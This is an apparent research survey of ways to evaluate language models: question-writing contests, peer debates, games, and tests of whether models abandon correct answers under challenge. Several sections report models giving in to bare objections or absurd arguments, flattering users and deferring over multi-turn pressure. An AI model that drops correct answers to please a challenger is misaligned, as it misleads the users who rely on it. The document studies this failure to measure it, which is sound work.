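Pratt and colleagues found some evidence that the skills of asking and answering questions overlap. They trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, only to write questions that one of two other models could solve. Its average accuracy rose from 54.2% to 57.2% on the mathematics competition AIME 2025 and from 43.9% to 44.9% on 400 olympiad problems, but fell from 68.1% to 67.4% on older AIME problems. These changes are small, but practice at asking questions seems to have slightly improved the model's answers, or at least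 not to have harmed them.

If question-writing is a distinct ability, rankings from different tests of it should match each other more closely than they match rankings from tests of answering. Gemini 3.1 Pro does well in all the recent question-writing tests. It had the second-highest hit rate in LivingArena, was the best author in MathDuels, and came first of five in Pratt and colleagues' test, ASK-E. But it is also excellent at answering questions. The three models that wrote questions in both LivingArena and ASK-E (Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) finished in the same order in both, which was also their order as answerers in LivingArena. The tests have too few models in common to show whether question-writing is a distinct ability.

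Accurate answerers differ widely in hits and rejections, which is the best evidence for an ability partly separate from answering. Much of that ability may be careful checking and a good sense of difficulty, and the MathDuels results show that neither requires insight into a particular opponent.

### Targeted and untargeted questions

Models can also rank one another quite well without targeting any particular model. *AutoBench* (Loi, Muià and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a randomly chosen model writes a task each round for itself and all the others. If the models rate the task highly enough, they all answer it and grade every answer, including their own. Models with higher scores get more weight as judges.

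After 40 rounds with twelve open models, AutoBench's ranking correlated at 0.78 with MMLU-Pro and 0.63 with GPQA. Using a single judge lowered these figures to 0.61 and 0.59. Loi and colleagues warn that models could reward the weaknesses they share. AutoBench gives models no credit for writing good questions, so it doesn't measure that skill. Still, its results show that a system can produce a plausible ranking without aiming questions at individual models.

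Untargeted questions can be hard, too. Xu and colleagues had four strong models write mathematics problems without any information about the solvers' earlier answers. When the models simply wrote a problem, the solvers failed 5.1% of the time. The failure rate rose to 9.5% when the models first planned what would make a problem difficult, and to 25.0% when they also had to write a harder version of the finished problem. An experiment on targeting should therefore put as much work into the untargeted questions as into the targeted ones. Otherwise, the effect of extra effort may be mistaken for an effect of targeting.

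Pratt and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison of targeted and untargeted questions. After four trial questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro's final question in ASK-E separated the two models 44.9% of the time. Gemini also wrote 50 untargeted questions with no trial questions beforehand, and Pratt and colleagues put each to all 190 pairs of models. Exactly one model solved the question in only 16.3% of cases, and both solved it in 81.7%.

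One example shows what targeting can look like. Gemini questioned a small Mistral model and a larger Qwen model, and both solved the first two trial questions. The third was to count the eight-letter sequences of A, B and C in which an A is never directly followed by a B. Qwen correctly answered 2,584, but Mistral answered 1,393. Both solved the fourth question, which was on a different subject. For its final question, Gemini returned to the problem Mistral had failed and changed it to six-letter sequences of A, B, C and D. Again, only Qwen found the correct answer, 2,911.

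The overall gain from 16.3% to 44.9% is large, but it need not come from finding weak points like this one. The models in ASK-E range from very small ones to Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Without trial questions, the questioner had no information about how strong its two models were, and most of its questions were too easy. Giving it only their scores on a mathematics test might have produced much of the same gain.

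Some of the gain may also come from having several attempts, because the questioner could reuse a trial question that had worked. Repeating it would often separate the pair again, even if the questioner had not identified why one model failed. If an untargeted question separates a pair 16.3% of the time, and four such questions were independent, at least one would separate the pair about 51% of the time (1 − 0.837⁴). The true chance is lower, because the untargeted questions mostly separated the same few pairs.

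ASK-E's questioners also did worst when both models were strong, since the final question then had to be very difficult and fall within the narrow gap between them. Good targeting matters most in debates between the leading models, because they are now hard to separate with one-shot tests.

Liu and colleagues argue that questions written to exploit one model's weaknesses may be trivial for other models and may make rankings unstable.

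The experiments show that trial questions help a model choose the right level of difficulty. They don't yet show that a question aimed at a particular weakness works better than an equally difficult one from a writer who knows how strong the opponent is but hasn't seen its answers.

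## What it shows when a model fails under challenge

A model sometimes gives up a correct answer when an opponent objects. Suppose a shop cuts a price by 20% and then raises it by 20%. Model A answers that the final price is 4% below the original, because 0.80 × 1.20 = 0.96. Model B objects that two equal and opposite changes cancel out. A then apologises and agrees that the price is the same as before.

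A's collapse could have any of three causes:

- Lack of understanding: A found its answer by recall or luck, and can't tell what is wrong with B's argument.
- Deference: A can tell that the argument is wrong, but gives up its answer because B objected.
- Trouble with long conversations: A does worse as the exchange grows, whatever B writes. It may lose track of the question, or of who claimed what.

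The exchange alone doesn't show which cause was at work, but some further tests would:

| Test | Lack of understanding | Deference | Trouble with long conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a new conversation, ask about a 50% rise followed by a 50% cut | Wrong | Right | Right |
| In a new conversation, ask whether B's argument is sound | Accepts it | Rejects it | Rejects it |
| Replace B's argument with "I don't think so" | Could go either way | Gives up its answer | Keeps its answer |
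| Replace B's objection with several friendly messages, then ask the question again | Keeps its answer | Keeps its answer | Gets it wrong |

Real models may show a mixture of these patterns, since a model with a weak grasp of a subject may also defer more.

An objection without an argument can still be a reason to reconsider. Suppose model A gives its answer a 90% probability of being right, and model B objects to 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. After an objection, that probability should fall to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or 69%, so A should lower its confidence but keep its answer. In Auto-Arena, however, the rules require each model to criticise the other, even if the other hasn't made a mistake. If B objects to every answer, the objection itself carries no information, and the probability should stay at 90%.

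### Two experiments from 2023

In *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?*, Wang, Yue and Sun (2023) started from the idea that real understanding should withstand a challenge. They took questions that ChatGPT had answered correctly and had it write a wrong solution to each. A second copy of ChatGPT then played a user who believed the wrong solution, and the two tried to settle on an answer over two more rounds. If they agreed on a wrong answer, the conversation counted as a failure. The researchers ran two conversations per question, and each side presented its solution first in one of them.

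| Test | ChatGPT, average failure rate | ChatGPT, failed at least one of the two | GPT-4, average failure rate | GPT-4, failed at least one of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 24.1% | 41.6% | 18.0% | 32.0% |
| PrOntoQA (logic) | 50.5% | 79.2% | 10.2% | 19.0% |
| StrategyQA (common sense) | 11.9% | 22.8% | 5.0% | 8.7% |

Some of the winning arguments were absurd. In one conversation, ChatGPT correctly worked out that 48 brownies were left after a party. The user argued that 66 brownies were "equivalent to 660 individual brownies", which would leave 480, and ChatGPT apologised for its supposed mistake.

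Wang and colleagues took such failures as reason to doubt that ChatGPT's correct solutions came from understanding. Some of their other results suggest deference. Before the debates, they asked ChatGPT whether each wrong solution was correct. It rejected 64% of the wrong solutions to the maths problems. In the debates, it still failed on 37.4% of the problems whose wrong solutions it had rejected, not much below the 41.6% for all the maths problems. Luck could explain some of the correct yes-or-no verdicts, but it is unlikely to explain so many.

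The order of speaking also affected how often ChatGPT failed, though it doesn't change what ChatGPT understands. On the maths problems ChatGPT failed 36.0% of the time when it presented first and 12.3% when the user did, while on the logic problems the rates were 37.8% and 63.2%. The researchers read 30 of the maths failures. ChatGPT simply gave in to the user in 15, argued only about minor points in nine, and misunderstood the user in six. At least the last group looks like a lack of understanding. The prompt also asked both sides to find the answer together, which encourages agreement more than a contest would.

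In the FlipFlop experiment, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023, *Are You Sure?*) challenged models' answers without giving an argument. They asked ten models questions from seven tests and challenged every answer, right or wrong. The much-quoted results, that the models changed 46% of their answers and accuracy fell by 17%, are averages over five different challenges. After a bare "Are you sure?", models changed 27.3% of their answers and lost 8.1 percentage points of accuracy. Putting "I don't think so" in front of the question raised these figures to 57.3% and 22.9 points.

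When asked "Are you sure?", the models gave up a larger share of their wrong answers (36.4%) than of their right ones (24.8%). Accuracy still fell because they had started with more right answers than wrong ones. At these rates, a model that starts with 75 right answers out of 100 gives up about 19 of them and changes about nine wrong ones, so its score falls even if all nine become right.

In FlipFlop, some models with similar initial accuracy differed widely in how often they changed their answers when challenged. Claude 2 started with 75.1% accuracy and Google's PaLM-bison with 79.2%, but Claude 2 changed 56.5% of its answers and PaLM-bison only 10.3%. Command-XL, which had the second-lowest initial accuracy of the ten models, was almost as steady as GPT-4, which had the highest. Training a small model, Mistral-7B, on synthetic conversations in which someone challenges an answer cut its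 loss of accuracy by 60%. Such training can teach a model how to respond to a challenge but probably adds little knowledge of law or science, so much of the original loss was probably due to deference.

### How newer models respond to pressure

A bare "Are you sure?" now seems to have less effect than it did in FlipFlop. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this challenge changed 4% to 11% of answers, while explicit false claims changed 15% to 34%. The two studies used different test questions, so the comparison is rough.

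Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, put 700 multiple-choice questions to nine reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. They followed each correct answer with eight challenges in random order. These included "Are you sure?", an insult, an appeal to majority opinion and the suggestion of a specific wrong answer. The last column gives the share of these conversations in which the model gave a wrong answer at least once, calculated from the paper's counts:

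| Model | First answers right | Gave way at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | 94.9% | 52.3% |
| Grok-4.1 | 92.4% | 14.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.9% | 40.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.4% | 16.1% |
| Qwen-3 | 89.9% | 20.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.7% | 4.8% |
| Grok-3 | 85.3% | 6.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 82.6% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.3% | 13.2% |

The rank correlation between accuracy and steadiness is −0.73, with an approximate 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.11. If we measure steadiness by average accuracy over the eight rounds instead, the correlation is −0.57 and the interval includes zero. Either way, the steadier models were not the more accurate ones. Part of the reason may be that a model defends only the answers it got right, so a more accurate model has to defend answers to harder questions. But Claude 4.5 had only 86 more answers to defend than GPT-5.1, and it gave way on 347 questions, compared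 with 33 for GPT-5.1.

This result matters for peer debate because a model that answers well but yields easily may lose to one that answers less well but holds firm. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) likewise found only a weak correlation between reasoning performance and resistance to misleading suggestions. Some of the best performers, such as DeepSeek V3.2, became highly vulnerable when the suggestion came with another model's mistaken reasoning.

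In a peer debate, the opponent supplies arguments as well as pressure. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of arguments alone. After a model answered an MMLU question correctly, they showed it a model-written argument for a wrong option, introduced only as reasoning that supported another choice. With reasoning modes turned off, seven models changed between 17.5% (Qwen3.5-35B) and 97.3% (Llama-3.1-8B) of their correct answers. GPT-5.1 changed 23.4%. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.5-9B each answered at least 80% of the questions correctly at first, but Llama-3.3-70B changed 75.8% of its correct answers and Qwen3.5-9B changed 39.3%.

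Argument quality seems to have mattered less than one might expect. Ten-sentence arguments changed 50.2% of answers on average, and single-sentence arguments changed 48.4%. When models faced one another's arguments, the identity of the challenged model explained 76.7% of the variation in the results, while the identity of the model that wrote the argument explained only 12.0%. If peer debates work similarly, their results on questions with a known answer may depend more on how readily each model changes its answer than on how well each one argues.

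The latest models still give in too often in at least some settings. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, for flattery and undue agreement over several turns, and found that such behaviour was common. An instruction to put accuracy first reduced it in all eight, which suggests that scores depend on the prompt as well as on any fixed ability.

### Evidence that separates deference from lost understanding

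Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, which allows a more direct test. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) looked at cases where one such model, Qwen3-32B, first gave up a correct answer under pressure. The written reasoning still reached the correct answer in about half of these cases on both general-knowledge questions and MMLU-Pro, and in 32% on GSM8K. There were few cases, and the 95% interval for MMLU-Pro runs from 35% to 65%.

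If a model still reaches the right answer in its reasoning after a challenge, it hasn't lost the ability to find that answer. But a wrong reply in such a case isn't always deference. In one example, a model was asked "Are you sure?" about its answer to an anatomy question. It concluded in its reasoning that C was correct, but replied with D. It also attributed its own earlier answer to the user. Confusion about who said what is a problem with following the conversation, and here a single challenge was enough to reveal it.

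Another test is whether a model gives up uncertain answers more readily than firm ones. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) measured how strongly models favoured each answer before any challenge. When a user then named a different answer, OLMo-2, Mistral and Llama-3.1 gave up weakly and strongly favoured answers about equally often. The paper calls this compliance, because someone weighing evidence would need more of it to abandon a firm answer. Qwen2.5 responded more sensibly, giving up nearly all its least certain answers but only about a quarter of its firmest.

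The effect of a challenge also depends on whether the objector names an alternative. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, found that a bare objection could unsettle small models' correct answers but almost never corrected wrong ones. Qwen2.5-7B repeated 81 errors when asked again. Repeating the question further fixed two of them, while stating the correct answer fixed 75% to 95%, depending on the wording. Suggesting plausible wrong answers also turned many right answers into wrong ones. A debater that proposes a rival answer is therefore likely to have more influence than one that only objects, even if its proposal is wrong.

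### Extra turns without an opponent

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured what happens when a model receives a task bit by bit. One problem was to work out how long a boy needs to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In one condition, a model got the whole problem at once. In another, it got the same facts, reworded and split over several turns, and could attempt an answer after each. In a third, it got those reworded pieces together in one message.

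Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores were 39% lower on average when models received the facts gradually. When all the pieces came in one message, models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss. Over ten runs of each task, the near-best score fell by 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs grew by 112%. The models could often still solve the tasks, but did so much less reliably. They tended to guess the missing details early and then rely on their own wrong attempts.

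These conversations also began with incomplete information, so they don't isolate the effect of extra turns. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the loss to a mismatch between what users mean and how models interpret them, rather than to a lack of capability. A peer debate, by contrast, begins with a complete question.

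Newer models' scores fall less under gradual disclosure, at least in mathematics. In the 2025 experiment, GPT-4.1 fell from 91.7% to 70.7% on problems taken from GSM8K. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 fell from 99.0% to 96.0% on the same test, though its conversations revealed the details in fewer steps. On a set of difficult web searches, gradual disclosure still lowered GPT-5.5's score from 65% to 46%.

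GPT-5.5's accuracy on GSM8K fell more when the task changed. It was 87.5% when the user twice moved to a related task that reused some of the details, and 80.5% when one conversation combined changes of task, corrections and gradual disclosure. A follow-up question in a debate is often a move to a related task. In the bakery example, B kept the price rise but asked instead what fall in sales would cancel it out. A model could fail such a question because it mixes up the old and new details. Asking the follow-up in a new conversation, with all the necessary details, would show whether the model can solve the underlying problem.

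*TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring the effect of extra turns alone, because each request is complete without the earlier ones. Models received each request both by itself and at the end of a conversation on related topics, with up to eight user messages in all. A judge model then compared the two replies from the same model. A win rate below 50% for the reply in conversation means that the earlier turns made it worse. GPT-5.2 scored 47.6%, GPT-4.1 42.0% and GPT-5 Chat 40.2%, while the small Qwen 3 8B scored 53.2%. The judge assessed preference rather than correctness, and this comparison didn't correct for length, so a model that shortened its reply to avoid repetition may have lost unfairly.

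Extra turns can also narrow the gap between models. In a comparison that used a fixed set of reference answers, GPT-5 Chat led GPT-5.2 by 88.5% to 83.5% on single requests, but only by 83.5% to 82.1% in conversation, even though no one had challenged either model.

Conversational skill appears partly separate from knowledge. When Graf and colleagues trained a version of Olmo 3 7B on 10,000 synthetic conversations, its win rate against its own single-turn replies rose from 30.1% to 42.9%, while its MMLU score fell from 66.7% to 61.4%. The contaminated models in KIEval seem to have changed in the opposite way, scoring higher on the test but conversing worse.

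### When both debaters expect to win

A model can also fail by never yielding. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had ten models hold 60 debates on policy questions, with an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech from each side. After every speech, each model privately rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100. The researchers then repeated the debates with each model facing a copy of itself:

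| Opponent | Average rating after the opening | Average rating at the end | Debates in which both sides ended at 75% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| A copy of itself | 64.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| A copy of itself, with a reminder that its chance was exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0% |

Only one side can win a debate, so the two debaters' true chances of winning must add up to 100%. If one debater rates its chance at 80% and the other at 75%, the ratings add up to 155%, which is 55 points too high whoever wins. A single answer can't prove miscalibration like this. A model that is 80% sure of a wrong answer may still be perfectly calibrated, because it should be wrong on one in five of the answers it is 80% sure of.

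The proof assumes that both sides have the same information. Here they nearly did, since each had read everything except the opponent's speech in the current round. Two well-calibrated debaters might still both be optimistic about one debate, for example if each had just written an unusually strong closing speech, but they can't both be optimistic on average. Every debate has one winner and one loser, so the average chance of winning is 50%, and an average rating of 83.3% is 33.3 points too high.

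This argument doesn't depend on knowing who won, which matters because the judge models often disagreed with one another and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate.

College debaters in an earlier study were overconfident too, with an average confidence of about 65%, but their ratings varied much more than the models' did. Prasad and Nguyen found no correlation between a model's overconfidence and its benchmark performance. Prompting models to consider how their opponent could win reduced the rise in their confidence during the debate from about ten points to three.

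Models' high ratings of their chance of winning don't show that they would refuse to correct a mistake. They were arguing for assigned sides, couldn't concede, and weren't rating whether their position was true. A model can also be overconfident at one time and deferential at another. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites research in which models were too sure of their first answers but then overreacted when contradicted.

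### Whether steadiness is worth measuring

Advocates of debate can reply that why a model collapses matters little to users, who need it to keep its correct answer when they question it. This is a good reason to test steadiness. The results for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.5-9B suggest that two models with the same score on a one-shot test may differ greatly in how useful they are to someone who argues with them. But a test should score steadiness separately from reasoning, since users can reduce deference with a prompt and developers can reduce it with training.

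Steadiness alone is also easy to fake. Wang and colleagues point out that a model told to always disagree would never fail their test, making the test meaningless. Real models show a milder version of this problem. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) added questions that models had first answered wrongly, then had a user or another source endorse the right answer. Models that looked less deferential also tended to be less likely to accept these corrections.

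A useful test needs to measure both how often a model corrects a wrong answer when shown a right one and how often it gives up a right answer when shown a wrong one. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives zero for a model that always yields and for one that never does. A model scores above zero only if it switches to right answers more often than to wrong ones.

In *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) measured how often models corrected wrong answers and gave up right ones in panels of three, where each model read the others' answers and revised its own. On hard mathematics problems, Qwen-7B corrected 62.2% of its wrong answers when Gemma-3-12B had the right one. When Gemma was told to defend a wrong answer, Qwen gave up only 2.6% of its right ones. The difference of about 60 points shows that even a small model can be selective about what it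 accepts. However, each panel contained two copies of Qwen, so a copy with the right answer often had another model agreeing with it, which cannot happen in a one-against-one debate.

Evaluators could report the same two rates from a peer debate for any question with a known answer. The judge's verdict on who won combines these rates with the quality of the first answers and the arguments, so a model that held firm for good reasons can get the same result as one that never changes its mind.

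## What debates on open questions measure: strategy, argument and reasoning

An open question, such as whether a city should make its buses free, has no answer key. A judge can therefore only compare how well the two sides argued, not check which one corrected a mistake or gave up a right answer. Advocates of such debates expect the result to reflect strategic ability as well as knowledge.

Strategic ability in a debate is skill at choosing what to say based on what the opponent has said and is likely to say next. It includes choosing which of the opponent's points to attack and arguing consistently from the first speech to the last.

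Suppose model A argues for free buses. It claims that twice as many people will ride them, and that the only cost to the city will be the lost fares. These claims conflict, because twice as many riders would need more buses and drivers. Before pointing this out, model B asks A how confident it is that ridership will double. If A insists that it will, A can't later answer the objection by saying that few new riders will come.

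B used reasoning to notice the conflict and strategy to ask the question first. If B then explains the problem well enough to change listeners' minds, it is also persuasive. A model can have one of these abilities without the others. It might notice the conflict but bury it among ten minor objections, or miss it and still win with a fluent speech.

A one-shot test can measure reasoning to a correct answer, and a survey of listeners before and after a speech can measure persuasiveness, both without an opponent. Measuring strategy requires an opponent, or at least a simulated one, so the strongest case for needing debate is to measure strategy.

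### Planning several moves ahead

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters*, built TreeDebater, a program that plans a model's speeches in a timed debate. Before the debate, it lists claims it could make, the likely objections to each, and possible replies to those objections. It scores each point and then computes a claim's strength on the assumption that the opponent will choose the most damaging objection:

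f_k(x) = f_0(x) − γ · max f_{k−1}(y)

Here f_0(x) is the claim's own score, y stands for each possible objection to it, and k is the number of moves the program looks ahead. The factor γ makes later moves count for less, since a debater may decide not to respond. The table uses invented scores and γ = 0.8 to compare two claims, each with one objection and one reply:

| Claim | Own score | Objection's score | Reply's score | Strength, one move ahead | Strength, two moves ahead |
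|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free buses cut traffic | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.66 |
| Free buses help poorer residents | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.52 |

There is a strong objection to the claim about traffic, so a debater that looks one move ahead would avoid it, but one that looks two moves ahead would choose it because there is a strong reply to that objection.

TreeDebater also records which claims are under attack during the debate, much as human debaters take notes. The researchers compared it with Agent4Debate, an earlier debating program, running both on the same language model. Any difference in their results therefore can't come from the model's knowledge, so the comparison is a useful test of whether strategy affects the outcome of a debate.

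In one experiment, TreeDebater and another program each wrote the next speech for the same unfinished debate, and people chose the better version. In combined results from two language models, TreeDebater won 60 of these comparisons, lost 30 and tied 36. Leaving out ties and treating the comparisons as independent, 60 wins out of 90 is about three standard errors above an even split. But TreeDebater also revised its speeches using feedback from a simulated audience, so better presentation may account for some of its lead.

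The transcripts give more direct evidence of strategy. In their rebuttals, human experts often returned to their own earlier claims instead of answering every point the opponent had just made. TreeDebater did the same, while Agent4Debate mostly responded to the latest speech. Without its record of the debate, TreeDebater used a narrower range of moves. A peer debate system could report similar counts, such as how often each model left a serious attack unanswered or contradicted itself.

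Full debates gave weaker results. The audience voted before and after each debate, and the researchers counted the votes that moved towards each side. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the language model, 46% of votes moved towards TreeDebater and 13% towards Agent4Debate. With DeepSeek V3, the figures were 40% and 30%. The Gemini test covered only four topics and the DeepSeek test seven, each debated twice before three people, so the percentages represent roughly 11 votes to 3 and 17 to 13.

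On four of the seven DeepSeek topics, the same side won both debates, whichever program argued for it. If one side of a question is much easier to defend, or the audience already favours it, good strategy may not change the result.

### The 2024 experiment with GPT-4 as judge

The side a model argued seems to have mattered just as much in the experiment by Moniri and colleagues. They used 25 topics and nine models, ranging from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4. Each pair of models debated every topic twice, swapping sides, with four rounds per debate. GPT-4 judged the transcripts on clarity, evidence, rebuttals, consistency, persuasiveness and other qualities. To win a topic, a model had to win both debates on it.

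The ranking looked sensible. Larger models finished above smaller ones from the same family, and newer generations finished above older ones. Of the 36 pairs of models, only three were in a different order from Chatbot Arena's in June 2024. The individual matches are less reassuring:

| Match | Topics won by the first model | Topics won by the second | Topics won by neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 against Llama 2 7B | 24 | 0 | 1 |
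| Llama 2 70B against Llama 2 7B | 9 | 0 | 16 |
| GPT-3.5 against Llama 2 70B | 2 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-4 against a copy of itself | 2 | 2 | 21 |

If the judge had decided each debate by coin toss, each model would have won both debates on about a quarter of the topics, leaving 12 or 13 of the 25 topics without a winner. The last two matches had 22 and 21 topics without a winner, far too many to be chance. Unless the judge called many individual debates a draw, it must usually have favored the same side of the topic, or the same place in the speaking order, regardless of which model had it.

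Swapping sides keeps this preference from favouring either model, but when each model wins once on a topic, the result doesn't show which is better. The gap between GPT-4 and Llama 2 7B was large enough to appear anyway. The difference between GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B comes from three of the 25 topics.

Moniri and colleagues also asked GPT-4 for the main reason behind each verdict, from a list of six: clarity, factuality, counterarguments, persuasiveness, conciseness and coherence. GPT-4 chose clarity and coherence most often. Coherence was a common reason for GPT-4's own wins, and conciseness for those of the small model Vicuna 7B.

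Taken at face value, these answers suggest that well-organised writing counted for more in the debates than skill at answering an opponent. But a judge model's stated reason may not be what determined its verdict. The list also had no entry for choosing the right point to attack or for anticipating a reply, and "coherence" could include keeping a consistent line, which is part of strategy.

Three student volunteers read the 50 debates between Llama 2 13B and Llama 2 70B and agreed with GPT-4's verdicts 81.3% of the time. So GPT-4's preferences were not peculiar to it, although people may reward clear writing too. Moniri and colleagues say in their abstract that the method assesses argumentative reasoning and the ability to recognise inconsistency. When discussing limitations, they say more modestly that they tested general conversational ability, which fits the evidence better.

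### An early public debate platform

In the same year, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence opened FlagEval-Debate, a platform where models debate in English, Chinese, Arabic and Korean. Expert debaters review the arguments, and the public votes. In *Letting Large Models Debate* (Hugging Face, 2024), the academy argued that debates reveal strong differences between models after only a few hundred matches, while ordinary votes often end in ties.

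The academy's evidence was a chart of wins and losses for anonymous models, in which one model clearly had more wins and another more losses. It didn't compare these results with those from the same number of ordinary votes. It held back its detailed findings on reasoning and argument until it had more expert reviews.

Some of the early differences had little to do with strategy. One model wrote speeches for both sides, and others agreed with their opponents when they should have disagreed. The academy dealt with these errors by changing the prompts and input format. Developers had tuned four of the 13 listed models for debate, and the academy had tuned the other nine, so a ranking would partly reflect how well each model had been prepared.

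### Models with and without extended reasoning

Lech Mazur's *LLM Debate Benchmark* (2026) helps show more closely whether debate results depend on reasoning. Two models debate a topic for ten turns, which include pressure questions that the opponent has to answer. They then swap sides and debate it again, and three judge models score the debates. The June 2026 ratings are based on 1,569 matchups.

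Some models appear in the ratings twice, once with extended reasoning before each reply and once without. The two versions should know much the same facts and write in a similar style. If debates on open questions depend heavily on reasoning, their ratings should be far apart. The third column assumes that the ratings use the Elo scale, and the last gives the approximate number of direct matchups needed to distinguish that win rate from an even split with 95% confidence:

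| Model | Rating gap between the two versions | Expected win rate of the higher-rated version | Direct matchups needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | about 56 | 58% | 150 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 19 | 53% | 1,300 |
| Grok 4.20 | about 10 | 51% | 4,600 |

On these figures, the two versions of Grok 4.20 are almost evenly matched, as are the two versions of Claude Sonnet 4.6. The simplest interpretation is that extended reasoning does little to help a model win such debates, but noise or the choice of topics could also produce small gaps.

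The ratings may be too noisy to show whether reasoning matters. If 30 models had shared the 1,569 matchups equally, each would have taken part in about 105, and the difference between two ratings would have a standard error of roughly 50 points. The true gap for Claude Sonnet 4.6 could then be zero, or it could be 100 points, which would mean a win rate of 64%. Even GPT-5.4's gap of 56 points would be only a little over one standard error.

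The judges contribute to the noise. Their agreement was 0.58 overall and 0.85 on clear wins, where 1 is complete agreement. If a win counts as clear when the judges gave the two debaters very different scores, the definition itself explains part of the higher figure. Debates between the two versions of one model are probably often close, and close debates are the hardest to judge.

The choice of topics could hide a real difference between models in another way. If one side always wins on four of seven topics, as in the DeepSeek trials of TreeDebater, each model wins once and loses once on those topics, which pulls its overall win rate towards 50%. A model that wins 57% of debates on the other three topics would then win only 53% overall. By the same calculation, GPT-5.4's 58% overall would correspond to about 69% on the topics where the debaters can affect the result.

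Some topics also give a model little to work out. Extended reasoning might help a debater estimate how many drivers a free bus service would need, but help less in a debate on whether museums should return old artworks. Even without extended reasoning, a model can work through an argument in its speeches, and ten turns give it several chances to do so.

A direct test would have the two versions of one model debate each other, both on topics that need calculation and on topics that don't. Researchers would first confirm with a one-shot test that extended reasoning improves the model's answers to questions about the same facts. If the version with extended reasoning then won more than half its debates only on the topics that need calculation, debates could measure reasoning, but not on the usual topics. If its win rate stayed near 50% on both kinds of topic, debates would be a poor test of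 reasoning, though they could still be useful for other purposes.

### Debates against people

In most of these experiments, models judge other models. *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) used people as both opponents and raters. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model Meta released in 2024, faced 20 experienced human debaters in 100 six-turn debates. Five raters read each anonymised debate, chose a winner and scored both sides on 11 qualities.

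The model won 256 of 500 verdicts (51.2%), with five raters for each of 100 debates, and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters by average score. Raters of the same debate judge the same speeches, so their verdicts aren't independent, and the margin of error is somewhere between four and ten points either way. The model was about as good as its opponents on average, but either side could have a modest advantage.

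The scores for separate qualities are more informative than the win rate. The model generally did better than people on presentation, including clarity, confidence and formality, but only equalled them on most measures of substance, such as evidence, originality and convincingness. Better presentation therefore didn't bring it many extra wins, at least with human raters. This is some evidence against the worry that polished prose decides such debates, although in 2024 GPT-4 often gave clarity as a reason for its verdicts. Separate scores would also make the results of a peer debate easier to interpret than a single verdict does.

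Persuasiveness can also depend on how much a debater can say. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and 56 elite debaters try to change people's views on British policy questions in one-to-one text conversations. These people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They helped choose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could earn performance bonuses.

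The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. They also averaged 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and replied almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds.

In a second study, 43 of the debaters came back after coaching that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They made 54% more checkable factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could be due to chance. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points, but its lead disappeared when the researchers held it to about 51 words and 92 seconds per reply.

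The limits restricted how much the models could say in each message and made them slower to reply, but didn't reduce their knowledge or reasoning ability. The study changed length and speed together, so it doesn't show which mattered more. Still, the result is a good reason to give both debaters the same strict word limit, as Auto-Arena does, when comparing their strategies.

The persuader in these conversations also had no opponent to attack its claims or set traps for it. It talked only to the person whose opinion it was trying to change. A model could do very well without the kind of strategy that B used in the debate about buses. Winning a debate against skilled people requires more, which may be one reason Llama 3.1 only drew level with them. The two experiments also used different models and measures of success, so there are other possible explanations.

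### Games whose winner is fixed by rule

In chess, as in a debate, a model has to choose targets and anticipate replies, but it wins by checkmate, so nobody has to judge who argued better. Games like this therefore offer a cleaner measure of strategic ability than debates do, provided that skill at the game is some indication of skill elsewhere.

Results from chess suggest that reasoning has a clear effect when the rules decide the winner. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), models with better reasoning played more strongly against Dragon 1, a chess program with adjustable strength. The best model, a version of OpenAI's o3, reached an estimated Elo rating of 758, far below a human master's. *ChessArena* (2025) found that models played much worse when they weren't allowed to write out their reasoning.

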